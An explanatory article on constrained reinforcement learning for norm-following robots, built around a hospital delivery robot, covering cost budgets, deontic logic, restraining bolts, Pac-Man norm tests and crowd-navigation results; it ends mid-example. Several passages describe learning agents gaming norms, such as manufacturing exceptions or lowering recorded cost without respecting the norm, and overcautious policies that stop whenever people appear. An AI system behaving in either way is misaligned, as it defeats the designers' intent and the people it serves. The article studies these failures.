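# Training robots to respect norms with constrained reinforcement learning

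## Norms, robots and learning from interaction

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to do a task as well as it can while keeping some measured quantity under a limit. The quantity might be energy use, collisions or the number of times the machine breaks a norm. A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, and it can be based on ethics, custom or law. Robots that share a building with people constantly encounter such rules, most of them unwritten, such as which side of the corridor to keep to, who enters the lift first and how close they can get to someone.

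Delivery robots are already widely used in hospitals to carry samples, meals, medication and supplies, according to *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), a survey of robots and other embodied AI in healthcare. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* follows Moxi, a 300-pound robot that a hospital near Seattle introduced in 2023 to carry bloodwork and medication, but one nurse said it often got lost in the corridors and ended up needing a handler. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) mentions a norm of the "may" sort at Danbury Hospital, where the robot has priority in a service elevator.

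Suppose a robot carries blood samples from a ward to the laboratory along a corridor where staff, patients and visitors also walk. It has one norm to follow, which is not to pass within one metre of a person.

### Norm, safety and comfort

The corridor rule is a social norm, which is distinct from a rule about safety or comfort. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists safety, comfort and compliance with social norms separately among its eight principles for robots that move around people. Safety means not harming anyone or anything, and comfort means not causing annoyance or stress. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that the principles overlap, but a robot in the corridor can violate any one of these three while satisfying the other two.

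Safety, comfort and compliance with a distance norm are separate. A robot that stays well over a metre from a patient but catches the wheeled drip stand beside him, tearing the line out of his arm, has kept the norm but failed on safety. A robot that trails a nurse at a metre and a half, lurching forward whenever she slows down, keeps the norm and hurts nobody, but makes her uneasy the whole way. A robot that passes seventy centimetres behind a doctor who is reading a chart and never notices it violates the norm without causing injury or unease.

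Our one-metre norm is a round number, but a realistic one. Francis and colleagues put the edge of "personal" space at 1.2 metres. In *Look Further* (2026), a study of a delivery robot for residential buildings, the robot slowed down or stopped 1.2 metres from people. The paper cites earlier findings that people were comfortable at about 1.19 metres from a robot with a neutral face. A robot that passes at 1.1 metres would therefore keep our norm but still be closer than some people like.

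Field evidence suggests that avoiding collisions is not enough for a robot to move well among people. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video analysis of cleaning robots in an airport, found that the robots mostly avoided hitting anyone but moved rather poorly among passengers. There were small delays and confusions, which the cleaning staff did a lot of unnoticed work to smooth over.

Many norms are conventions, so a robot cannot work them out from its task alone. Francis and colleagues point out, for example, that driving on the left is no more efficient than driving on the right. Norms also depend on context. In an example from the same paper, a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, and politeness matters less than arriving. Somebody has to make the non-technical decision about which norms give way and when.

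### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning describes the robot's situation at each moment as a *state*, which includes its position, its speed and where the people are. In practice the robot has only sensor readings of these, which can be wrong. In each state it takes an *action*, such as a change of speed or direction, and the world moves to a new state. This set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

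The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses. For each state it gives a probability to every available action. Nobody writes it by hand; it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network over many attempts. Each attempt is an *episode*, here one delivery from ward to laboratory. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that stands for success at the task, and training looks for the policy that collects the most of it. Written out, with R₀, R₁, R₂ for the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is

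J_R(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where E is the average over all the deliveries that policy π might produce. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of the same reward now.

Suppose the reward depends only on speed, with the robot losing one point for every second the delivery takes. (We ignore discounting, which doesn't affect the point.) The trip takes 40 seconds in an empty corridor. This time a nurse is standing at a medicine trolley, and the robot can either squeeze past her at a distance of sixty centimetres or wait eight seconds until she moves. Squeezing past scores −40 and waiting scores −48. Training will therefore teach the robot to squeeze past, because the reward is the same whether the obstacle is a nurse or a cabinet.

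### What a penalty does

A natural fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each close pass. With a penalty of 5, the robot still squeezes past, because an eight-second wait would reduce its reward by 8. With a penalty of 10, it waits. But if the nurse is deep in conversation the next day and the wait is twenty seconds, the robot squeezes past despite the penalty. The penalty sets how much reward the robot loses per violation, but the number of violations still depends on how busy the corridor is and on the rest of the reward. If the laboratory asks for faster deliveries and an engineer doubles the weight on time, the eight-second wait reduces the reward by 16, and the robot goes back to squeezing past even though the penalty meant to represent the norm hasn't changed.

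The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a robot with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its estimates of future reward are inaccurate.

A large enough penalty can provably make the best policy a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the robot stays forever and receives −C at every step. A robot that stays safe forever collects at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward a safe step can bring. Comparing the two totals shows how large C must be for the best policy to always take the safe action. This doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) cautions that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration, meaning that the robot does not try enough different behaviour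 to learn from. *CSPO* (2026) reports that penalties applied only to the excess over a limit also often need large coefficients, which can make the learned behaviour overly cautious. In a corridor, for example, such a robot might stop whenever it sees somebody.

The trap also suits a crash much better than a breach of a norm. After a close pass, the robot continues its delivery, and few people would accept an unlimited delay to avoid a single pass at ninety-five centimetres. People usually want breaches of a norm like this one to be rare, and a penalty is an awkward way to specify that.

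### A limit instead of a price

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, asks for it directly. The robot still receives its reward at each step. Alongside it, training records a second number, the *cost*, which stands for breaking the norm: say 1 for each step at which the robot is passing someone at less than a metre, and 0 otherwise. Nobody adds the two together. The problem is then to

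maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is the expected total reward from before, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost, given by the same formula with cost in place of reward. The number d is the *budget*, the most cost that the policy may incur, usually as an average per episode. Any policy that stays within the budget is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward. With no discounting and d = 2, the robot may spend at most two steps per delivery too close to someone, on average over many deliveries. If designers expect a busier corridor, d can stay the same, and training has to find a policy that delivers more slowly.

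The definition in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows several costs, each with its own limit. A second norm, such as keeping to the right, would have its own cost and limit, so the robot could not make up for crowding patients by always keeping to the right.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that a single reward, summed over time, is enough to express any goal. If so, a penalty in the reward could replace the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, argues that a CMDP cannot in general be rewritten that way, and one of its examples can be adapted to the corridor. Let x be the probability that the robot waits when it meets someone. Each wait loses one unit of reward, and the norm requires waiting at least half the time, so the best policy is x = ½. Now replace the requirement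 with a bonus of λ for each wait. The robot's expected score is (λ − 1)x, so it should never wait if λ is below 1 and always wait if λ is above 1. At exactly 1 every policy scores the same, so no value of λ makes x = ½ the only best policy.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves a similar result for a simple curve. Every fixed penalty leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or stays so far within it that performance suffers greatly, and the right solution lies between the two. This is probably weaker evidence about robots, because real encounters vary in length. A fixed penalty makes waiting worthwhile in some and not in others, so some penalty will often bring the robot close to a given limit.

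 The more practical trouble is finding that price.

In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, the goal was to remove half of a neural network's parameters. Finding a penalty that achieved this took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. The network was a classifier, not a robot, but extra training runs are at least as burdensome for a robot. They also argue that constraints help with accountability. A penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself, and lowering it can look like routine tuning. A budget is a true or false claim about the robot, so a hospital can check it, publish it or object to it, and anyone who raises it has visibly relaxed the norm.

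Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. Comfort comes in degrees, so on that view it could reasonably stay in the reward and be weighed against other things, while the one-metre norm becomes a constraint with a budget. They also concede that a limit met in training may not hold on new data.

### Bodies and people

This kind of learning happens through embodied interaction, in which the robot acts through a body, the action changes its surroundings, and the change affects what it senses and does next. The body may be simulated or physical. In simulation, a program computes how the robot and the people around it move, so violating a norm harms nobody. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that trial and error on a physical robot uses up time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failure may damage something or leave the robot stuck.

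Contact with people adds another difficulty because people respond to the robot. The University of Nottingham's *new study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* reports research by Stuart Reeves, Hannah Pelikan and Marina Cantarutti on delivery robots in public. People moved aside for the robot or slowed down to stay behind it, and a window cleaner paused his work to let it through. A hospital robot could similarly keep its one-metre distance because nurses stepped aside. Its recorded cost would be zero, but whether it had respected the norm would be debatable.

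### Where the two ideas come from

The mathematics of constrained reinforcement learning predates the interest in teaching robots norms. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave a unified theory of controllers that have several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimise one cost while keeping others under set limits. If a problem has a finite number of states and a known model of how they change, linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the best policy. A robot with cameras and a neural network is far from meeting those conditions. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues wrote that methods for such systems were still lacking and proposed an algorithm to fill the gap.

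The idea that robots should learn norms from the people around them has a separate history. *From social interaction to ethical AI* (Rolf, Crook and Steil, 2018) set out a roadmap for developing socially acceptable machines, calling for social reward mechanisms, learning architectures that go beyond plain reinforcement learning, and a notion of "needs" to connect rewards with higher-level goals. The abstract of a talk with the same title, on the University of Oxford's site, explains that much of the debate on machine ethics had focused on moral dilemmas on which humans themselves disagree. It argues that designers can vet an ordinary product before release, but a machine that keeps learning from people may change afterwards, so it has to be receptive to their feedback about what is acceptable. The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* (2025) describes a more recent version of the idea,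 in which robots learn from smiles, frowns, raised voices and people stepping away.

For some time the two lines of work had little to do with each other. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews research on reinforcement learning and ethical behaviour published before January 2024, and its tables list 22 works that modify the reward function and only three that use constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The roadmap also refers to social *reward*, and if a frown enters the reward, a fast enough delivery can outweigh it. The same frown can instead serve as evidence of a violation and count towards a cost, which the budget limits however fast the delivery is.

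## Turning a norm into a cost

A cost of 1 for each step a robot spends passing someone at less than a metre describes a simple norm, one that forbids a single thing at all times, without exceptions. Most norms in a hospital corridor have more structure, and a designer can lose some of it when turning them into a number per step.

### The parts of a norm

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, sorts norms into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the two can be treated the same way. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) makes this point and keeps both forms only because some norms read more naturally as obligations and others as prohibitions.

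Many norms are also conditional. Suppose the robot must sound a chime whenever it comes to a blind corner. Logicians write this as O(α|β), meaning that α (sounding the chime) is obligatory when β (being at a blind corner) is true. A per-step cost can express this norm fully if it is 1 at any step where the robot is at a blind corner and silent, and 0 at every other step.

A permission on its own should add no cost, whether or not the robot uses it. For example, a robot with priority in the service elevator may use it or give it up. Permissions take more work when they make an exception to a prohibition. If the hospital lets the robot pass people at sixty centimetres while it carries an emergency drug, the cost has to be 0 for those passes, and the robot's state has to include what it is carrying. Exceptions can also create loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*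 (Alcaraz, 2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms, and includes tests where the agent itself can bring about the state that defeats a norm. Our robot might learn to pick up an urgent item from the pharmacy before every trip so that the exception always applies.

An exception also depends on definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the example of a traffic rule that forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn if it is safe. A machine needs to be told that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Such "counts as" rules are called constitutive norms, and the robot in the corridor needs many of them. Whoever writes the cost function decides, deliberately or not, whether somebody behind a glass door counts as near, and whether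 the robot has passed a visitor who walks up to it while it is standing still.

Norms can also conflict. If a patient is shuffling along the right-hand wall, the robot can't keep right, keep its distance and keep moving. Two separate costs will accurately measure violations of each norm, but they don't determine which norm should take priority. With both budgets at zero, the robot's only feasible choice is to wait for the patient to move.

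### When the norm is already broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies once another duty has been broken. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of drivers who must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, they should slow down to leave more space in front.

For our robot, the norm might be "stay a metre away; if you cannot, slow down". Suppose a parked bed forces the robot to travel two metres of corridor within a metre of the patient in it, and each half-second step there has a cost of 1. At one metre per second, the robot takes four steps, for a total cost of 4. At half that speed, it takes eight steps, for a total of 8, so the cost meant to protect the patient penalises slowing down. Assigning a cost of 1 to each pass instead of each step doesn't solve the problem, because fast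 and slow passes then have the same cost, and the reward, which depends on travel time, favours the fast one.

Logicians met the same difficulty long before roboticists did. In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, where everyone does as they should. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains why this definition fails after somebody breaks the main duty. The world is then no longer ideal, whether or not they do the next best thing. Distinguishing these two outcomes requires several levels of better and worse, but a cost of 1 for any breach has only two.

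A second cost supplies the missing level. The first cost is 1 for every close pass, and the second is 1 for every close pass above half a metre per second. Keeping a metre away then scores (0, 0), a slow close pass (1, 0) and a fast one (1, 1). Each cost has its own budget, so the designer can allow a few unavoidable close passes and almost no fast ones. A single graded cost, say 1 for a slow pass and 3 for a fast one, would also restore the levels, but a budget of 3 would then allow either three slow passes or one fast one, and the robot would learn whichever mix delivered the samples sooner.

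### Deadlines and memory

Applying a cost once per pass requires a record of whether it has already been applied during the current pass, because the cost in a Markov decision process can depend only on the present state and action. Norms with deadlines have the same problem. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* uses the example "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps", which nobody can judge from a single step. In the corridor, a norm might require the robot to clear a doorway within ten seconds of a nurse's request, but a snapshot of the robot in the doorway doesn't show when she asked.

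Linear temporal logic can state exactly when a run breaks such a norm, though it has no formula that faithfully expresses "ought". It adds terms such as "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary true-or-false logic, and a variant called LTLf covers runs that come to an end, as a delivery does. The formula for breaking the chime norm is ♢(β ∧ ¬α), which means that eventually (♢) the robot is at the corner (β) and (∧) does not (¬) chime (α). For the doorway it is ♢(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), which means that at some point the nurse asks (β) and the doorway is not clear (¬α) until (U) the deadline (δ). A third pattern covers conditions that must hold continuously, such as keeping the lights dim while the robot is in a ward.

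Software can translate a formula of this kind into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The doorway automaton starts in "no request" and moves to "pending" when the nurse speaks. If the robot clears the doorway within ten seconds, the automaton returns to "no request". Otherwise it moves to "violated", and the cost for that step is 1. At two steps a second, the automaton needs twenty versions of "pending" to count ten seconds. During training, the automaton's state is part of the robot's state, so the cost again depends only on the present.

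The extra memory makes the learning problem bigger. For five norms with three automaton states each, an algorithm that stores a separate value for every state needs a table up to 243 times as large, because the automaton sizes multiply. A neural network scales better because it can take the automaton states as additional inputs, and the number of these inputs grows only with the sum of the automaton sizes.

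### Restraining bolts

Three papers from TU Wien combined these pieces and tested them. They build on the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after the Star Wars device that makes droids obey. The original bolt pairs each temporal formula with a bonus that the agent receives for satisfying it.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), showed why a bonus is a bad fit for conditional norms. The norm "if at a tree, don't cut wood" holds whenever the agent is not at a tree, so the agent collects its bonus even when it does nothing. In their example, a merchant in a small grid world earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each one it sells at the market, plus a bonus r at every step where it isn't breaking the ban on wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must be above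 about 103 before the merchant will leave the trees alone. But r must also be below about 60, or the merchant does better by giving up on the market and lingering among bandits, fruitlessly trying to escape, because every extra step brings another bonus, so no value of r works. A corridor robot with a bonus for following the chime norm could likewise collect it all day by standing somewhere with no corners.

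The normative restraining bolt instead gives the agent a penalty when it breaks a norm and nothing otherwise. When an exception applies, the agent also receives a matching bonus that cancels the penalty. The automaton resets after each violation so that the next one is penalized too. Neufeld and colleagues found the reset essential. Without it, the merchant would have no reason to obey a norm after breaking it once, since the penalty would apply either way.

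Three further tests used a larger map, with 5,000 training episodes each. In the contrary-to-duty test, the merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous square and 120 for failing to hand over its goods if bandits attacked it there. The map forced it through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though the route through it offered more resources. In the exception test, it could take wood only when it had none, and it did so exactly once. In the deadline test, it had to reach the market before sunset, and it chose a shorter, less profitable route.

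The behaviour was right in all three cases, but the authors had found the penalties by trial and error, the same search that makes ordinary penalties awkward. The automata don't depend on that search, though. Each one counts violations, and a designer could give that count a budget in a CMDP instead of a weight in the reward.

### Ranking the norms

A year later, the same three authors, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, replaced the guesswork with a calculation. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each norm as a separate objective, so the designer only has to rank them. The ranking is lexicographic. Of all possible policies, the method keeps those that break the top norm least, then narrows these to the ones that break the next norm least, and so on down the list, with the robot's task last.

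An algorithm then finds the policies that are best under some combination of weights, and linear programming finds the smallest penalties that make the desired policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under these penalties respects the ranking. This is consistent with the earlier result that no penalty can make a robot wait exactly half the time. Breaking a norm as rarely as possible is an extreme, which a large enough penalty can reach, whereas a budget usually requires behavior between the extremes.

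The tests used the merchant again. In the first, reaching the market before sunset ranked above staying out of danger, and the only way to the market led through a dangerous square. With the danger norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous square and avoided the second. The computed penalty was 57.5 for the danger norm but only 15.5 for the more important sunset norm. Each penalty has to offset whatever the agent could gain elsewhere by breaking the norm, so a hospital inspecting its robot's priorities couldn't infer the ranking from the penalties and would need to see the ranking itself.

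Another test changed the norms partway through. The merchant was forbidden to cut wood for the first 15 steps, after which a permission let it cut wood if it was carrying none. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. Because each norm has its own learned values, designers can suspend one without repeating the part of the calculation that takes the most computation.

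That calculation takes a lot of computing time, however. Finding two penalties for the first test took about two and a half hours, even on a small grid, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of states. The paper also describes its table-based learning as unsuitable for complex settings.

### When a strict ranking is too strict

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) raises a more basic objection to strict rankings. Any journey carries some risk of collision, while staying in the garage may carry none, so a self-driving car that ranks avoiding collisions above everything else will stay in the garage. A delivery robot that ranked keeping its distance above everything else would stay in its charging bay for the same reason.

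Their alternative lets a large gain on a lesser norm outweigh a slight loss on a greater one. They train policies under many combinations of penalties and score each policy with a formula. With two ranked norms, it is

score = (share of the maximum reward) + b × (compliance with the lesser norm) + b² × (compliance with the greater norm)

where compliance is 1 for no violations and falls towards 0 as they increase. The number b sets how strict the ranking is. Suppose the robot's greater norm is distance and its lesser norm is getting samples to the laboratory before they spoil. Policy A scores 0.99 on distance and 0.60 on the deadline, while policy B scores 0.98 and 0.95. Ignoring the small reward term, b = 10 gives A 105 points and B 107.5, so B wins. At b = 100, A wins by 9,960 to 9,895. The switch comes at b = 35, and no amount of training can tell a hospital which side of 35 to be on.

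The test world was Pac-Man, in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. A "vegan" norm forbade eating ghosts, which the game rewards. A "hungry" norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. It conflicted with the vegan norm and took priority over it. A contrary-to-duty norm required Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost. For each set of norms, the search tried 100 combinations of penalties. The table gives the results for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of two standard learning algorithms in the study, averaged over 20 trained policies.

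| Norms in force | Ghosts eaten per game | "Hungry" violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | – | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |
| Both, plus giving up a turn | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% | 1,030 |

When both norms apply, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost, and it averaged 1.03. With all three norms, it skipped its lost turn only about three times in a thousand games. The choice of algorithm made a big difference. The other algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), did well on the vegan norm but broke the hungry norm in about 40 per cent of games when the two conflicted, and won only 18 per cent. Raising b slightly improved compliance with the higher norm but markedly reduced compliance with the lower one, which supports the case against strictness.

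These experiments take place in small simulated worlds, without robots or people. Neufeld and colleagues assume that the program always has correct labels for whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, and they warn that wrong labels would produce undeserved or missing penalties. When the agent had to learn from the screen image instead of prepared features, training failed on every set of norms that contained a conflict. Because a robot relies on cameras, this is probably their most relevant result for the corridor.

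### The letter and the spirit

All of this assumes that someone can write the norm down. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that purely data-driven training, including reinforcement learning, misses what matters most about many norms.

They start from the claim that norms have unstated limits and purposes, which competent people understand. The norm of waiting at a red light doesn't require waiting forever at a broken one. A robot in a hospital hallway should reply when a visitor greets it, but it shouldn't stop in a busy passage to do so.

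The next premise is that these things can't be learned from behaviour alone. An observer who never sees an action can't tell whether it is forbidden or just not worth doing. If they do see it, it might be permitted or might be an unpunished violation. Praise and blame help less than one might expect, because people who follow the letter of a norm but miss its point tend to get rolled eyes rather than sanctions. Arnold and Scheutz mention a shopper who brings twelve giant cases of bottles to the "12 items or less" queue.

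The last premise is that two cases that call for the same norm may have no obvious feature in common, so a learner can't handle new situations simply by generalising from what past cases looked like. They ask whether it would take 100, 1,000 or more examples of human feedback to teach "wait for your turn", and conclude that a robot needs explicit concepts and common-sense inference as well as data.

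The premise about behaviour is strong against a robot that learns its norms purely by watching, but much weaker against a constrained robot with a written cost, because the designers have already stated what is forbidden and separated it from what is merely slow. A cost learned from human examples would bring the problem back. A written cost still captures only the letter of a norm, so the rest of the argument applies to it fully. In 2019 a delivery robot in Pittsburgh, waiting at a kerb for the light, blocked a wheelchair user trying to get off the crosswalk. If our robot stops a metre and a half from a wheelchair user, in the only gap between two parked beds, it blocks the way but records a cost of zero.

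One reply is to add the missing norm, here a cost for blocking somebody's only way through. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that adding qualifications ever captures the spirit of a norm, and they are probably right about robots in general. But a robot that does one job on one route encounters fewer surprises, and its designers can add costs as complaints come in. Arnold and Scheutz also accept that people won't always expect robots to understand such subtleties, and they want a robot to make clear how limited its grasp of norms is.

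Another reply is that logic and learning can be combined, as Arnold and Scheutz themselves recommend. Restraining bolts partly do this, since the norms are explicit formulas and only the behaviour is learned. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even when they conflict. Neither approach enables a robot to notice that a norm no longer serves its purpose in a case nobody foresaw. The question of how many examples a robot would need is rhetorical and dates from 2023. Answering it would take an experiment, and a model that has already learned from a great deal of writing about manners might need far fewer examples than a robot starting from nothing.

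### Bad norms

The opposite worry is that robots will follow norms too closely, which would make norm compliance the wrong design goal. As Arnold and Scheutz summarise it, Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue that norms can lock in outdated or oppressive practices, and that the people who suffer from them often lack the power to change them. A robot bound by current norms repeats those practices and so hinders changes that ought to happen. Norms may also change faster than anyone updates the robot's code.

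Suppose everybody in our hospital makes way for doctors and nobody makes way for cleaners. A robot that learns from people's behavior how much distance to keep will stay well clear of doctors and pass close to cleaners. It will do this on every shift for as long as the hospital uses it.

Arnold and Scheutz reply that once a robot moves among people, norms apply to it whether or not its designers thought about them, and that a robot with no explicit norms is at least as easy to misuse. Making norms explicit also lets critics find and attack them. They add that efforts to change norms often rely on other norms, such as fairness. They acknowledge that the objection deserves a more thorough response than they give it.

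Their reply is a good argument against leaving norms out altogether, but it doesn't resolve the worry about which norms to include. Olson, at Northwestern University, argues that a system that learns norms only from what people do and say will be ethical only if its inputs happen to be good, and he proposes moral guard rails that don't depend on that evidence. A written cost that applies equally to every person within a metre of the robot would be a modest guard rail of this kind in the corridor. It would protect the cleaners even if nobody else in the building made way for them.

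Ordered restraining bolts partly address the complaint about slow updates, since they let designers suspend a norm without retraining from scratch. But someone still has to notice that the norm is bad and have the authority to switch it off, and the cleaners who could report the problem may have no say in how the hospital configures its robot.

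## Where the cost signal comes from

Constrained training needs a cost at every step, and there are too many steps for a person to supply each cost by hand. One of the robots described below trained for twenty million steps. A designer can write a formula for the cost, or software can infer it from demonstrations, from people's labels on recorded runs, or from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on pictures and text that can judge what a camera image shows. Training lowers the recorded cost by whatever means work, so a robot may learn to lower it without respecting the norm.

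### Yes or no, or how much

Our corridor robot has mostly had a yes/no cost for close passes. This is easy to explain and check, but it ignores how close the robot gets. A step at 99 centimetres and a step at 30 centimetres both get a cost of 1, so if a parked bed forces the robot closer than a metre, the cost gives it no reason to stay as far away as it can.

A graded cost could be the depth of the intrusion, which is one metre minus the distance. The two steps, at 99 and 30 centimetres, then cost 0.01 and 0.70. Moving from 50 centimetres out to 60 also lowers the cost, so the robot can learn from improvements before it manages to stay a full metre away. However, the budget is harder to interpret. A budget of 0.7 metres per delivery allows one step at 30 centimetres or seventy steps at 99, and people in the corridor probably wouldn't consider those equally bad. If the designer squares the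 depth, one step at 30 centimetres has the same cost as 4,900 steps at 99. Every graded cost determines how many small intrusions count as much as one large one, even if nobody chose that number deliberately.

### A robot among twenty pedestrians

In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a hand-written graded cost in a simulated crowd. The robot had to travel 8 to 12 metres across a 12-metre-wide square shared with 20 pedestrians who often changed direction. The pedestrians couldn't see the robot, so they never moved out of its way.

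The cost measures how far the robot intrudes into circles around each person. One circle surrounds the person's current position and leaves a gap of 25 centimetres between the person's body and the robot's. Two more surround the person's predicted positions at the next two steps. These two are sized by conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin, so someone who walks erratically gets more room. The cost at each step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion into any circle, in metres. The budget of 0.4 per trip therefore allows about 16 centimetres of intrusion in total.

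The robot trained with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that raises the weight on cost while the average cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. Yao and colleagues compared it with three alternatives that received the same predictions and error margins. Each figure is an average over three trained robots.

| What training used | Trips completed | Trips with a collision | Seconds per completed trip | Share of time in people's future paths |
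|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 94.08% | 5.92% | 13.35 | 8.81% |
| Fixed penalty on intrusion | 94.91% | 5.09% | 13.47 | 6.68% |
| Limit on collision rate | 93.79% | 5.71% | 19.94 | 4.74% |
| Limit on intrusion | 96.93% | 2.93% | 17.54 | 2.72% |

The robot trained with a 3 per cent limit on its collision rate collided in 5.71 per cent of test trips. The robot trained with a limit on intrusion instead collided in less than 3 per cent. Yao and colleagues explain that a collision cost arrives only at the end of a trip, so training has to identify which of many earlier movements caused the crash, whereas an intrusion cost gives feedback during the trip. The intrusion cost is graded and also starts before contact, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Testing a yes/no cost for entering the same circles would do so, but the researchers didn't test one.

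The advantage over the fixed penalty is less clear. The constrained robot took 30 per cent longer per trip, and some of its safety probably comes from taking more roundabout routes. When Yao and colleagues doubled the budget to 0.8, a single trained robot completed 94.56 per cent of trips, collided in 5.44 per cent and took 13.60 seconds per trip, about the same results as with the fixed penalty. They tried only one size of penalty, so a larger one might have matched the results of the stricter budget. The constraint makes the trade-off easier to set, because the average cost settled near whichever limit they chose.

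All the robots did worse when a fifth of the pedestrians could rush at up to 2 metres per second, a third faster than anyone in training. The constrained robot's success rate fell from 96.93 to 87.17 per cent, and it collided in 12.75 per cent of trips. The fixed-penalty robot's success rate fell further, to 80.53 per cent. People sometimes run in hospitals, so the rushing test is probably the more relevant one for our corridor.

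Yao and colleagues also ran the trained policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace. The robot detected people with a laser scanner that updated about six times a second. When a person was about to cross its path, the robot slowed down and steered behind that person. In another run, it passed through a dense group to reach its goal. The paper describes these runs but doesn't count successes and failures, so they show that the policy can work outside simulation, but not how often. Some failures occurred because the scanner missed people or the light changed.

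The work, from July 2024, claimed the best results on the CrowdNav benchmark at that time. Researchers have since applied constrained training to robots that act directly from camera images, including the 2026 system ShieldVLA, described below. These robots may not have a list of people's positions from which to calculate distances.

#### Low cost, same behaviour

A robot can score well on a hand-written cost in several ways without respecting the norm. It could always keep the 25-centimetre gap, which is a good buffer against collisions, and still break our one-metre norm every time it passes someone. Because only the deepest intrusion counts, a robot that is already crowding one person can also crowd a second without increasing its cost, as long as it stays further from the second person than from the first.

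The robot can also learn to rely on people to avoid it. Yao and colleagues trained one version among pedestrians who stepped aside. It collided in 0.93 per cent of trips when pedestrians stepped aside and in 49.52 per cent when they ignored it. Robots trained among people who never reacted did well in both settings, so simulated crowds for a corridor robot should include people who don't react to it, such as those looking at their phones.

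A robot could also wait outside the crowd, since the reward has no explicit penalty for time. The constrained robots rarely waited too long, as only 0.13 per cent of their trips ran past the 50-second limit. A bonus for arriving and a smaller one for progress were apparently enough to keep them moving.

### Inferring the limit from demonstrations

If nobody can write the cost down, a robot might infer it by watching people who already follow the norm. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes the reward is known and infers a constraint that explains why the demonstrator passed up more rewarding options.

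*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) outlines two ways to infer constraints from demonstrations. The first searches for routes that would have been better than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator was acting optimally, each of those routes must break some hidden constraint. The second looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

Our delivery example can illustrate the second approach. Suppose a porter meets a nurse at her trolley. He can squeeze past (a score of −40), wait (−48), or detour through the next ward (−60). People aren't perfectly consistent, so we assume he picks an allowed option with probability proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the option's score and τ sets how often he makes a poor choice. We set τ to 4. We watch ten deliveries, and he waits every time.

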